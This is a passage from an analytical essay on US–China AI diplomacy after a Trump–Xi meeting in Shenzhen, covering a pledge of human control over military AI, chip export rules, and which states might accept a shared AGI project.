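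- **Human control of military AI.** Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement mentioned this.
- **More cooperation.** The Chinese account of the meeting promised closer cooperation on AI, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

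An incident channel is easy to accept because neither side gives up any chance of winning, and both gain if it stops them from mistaking an accident for an attack. The military promise will be harder to keep, because each side will be tempted to let machines make decisions if they do so faster than people. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Seven weeks before the meeting, the American defence secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

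*Still racing*

American officials say openly that these talks don't end the race. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent called the United States "obviously" ahead and said it must stay there. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent considers American companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

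Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from using them abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China objected and threatened countermeasures.

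Trump has also suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. This resembles the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, in which the leader hands over older technology and keeps its lead. But the United States isn't asking China to stop its own research in return, and China has little interest in depending on American chips. It has ordered few of the H200 chips it can already buy with a licence, which Bessent attributes to China's efforts to develop its own.

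China's government presents its AI dialogue with the US as part of a wider system. According to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the UN should have a central role in governing AI. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A UN system would give China more influence than an organisation of American allies would. China also has a veto in the Security Council, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

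### Who meets the conditions now?

A pooling agreement can work only if each member prefers a share of AGI to racing for it, believes the others will keep the agreement, and accepts that a common body can overrule it. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of state, as of early December 2026.

| State | Would a share be worth accepting? | Could it trust the promise? | Would it accept a binding body? |
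|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only a large one | Partly, while it is ahead | No |
| China | Probably, even a fairly small one | No | Perhaps through the UN, but inspections would be difficult |
| Chip suppliers | Yes, if they get something early | Only while the leader needs them | Perhaps, with American protection |
| EU and other middle powers | Yes | Among themselves, to some extent | EU members already do on trade |
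| Laggards | Almost any share | No | Probably, since they have little to lose |

The United States is the main obstacle. Its government is confident of its lead and rejects international control. KJZZ reports that Trump has said he won't let American companies build data centres abroad. Forethought's plan depends on putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States, which the American government currently seems unlikely to accept, even with close allies.

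Even if Trump is right that the winner takes everything, a cautious American government should want some insurance against losing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, and China thinks its own chance is 30%. With logarithmic utility, a deal would be possible because together they would need only about 4,000 of the 10,000 units, but with linear utility they would need about 12,000, more than there is to divide. The official statements don't show which assumption is more accurate, but they emphasize the rewards of winning much more than the danger of defeat.

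China has more to gain from a guaranteed share because it is behind. But Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on. China would also have to trust a country that is still tightening limits on China's access to chips, and it would probably want an equal share of computing power as well as money.

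Suppliers and middle powers could start sooner, because they could form a joint project without China. But the suppliers depend on American protection and may not want to join a project that the United States opposes. Laggards would sign almost anything that paid them, but getting them to sign wouldn't stop the race.

Neither government's official statements propose sharing ownership of AGI or dividing its proceeds. Those ideas come from outside researchers, whose proposals include Forethought's organisation, Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, and the bridge powers' project. The two governments have confirmed in writing that they will talk and warn each other about incidents.

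Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, and a promise to share AGI would probably have to last much longer.
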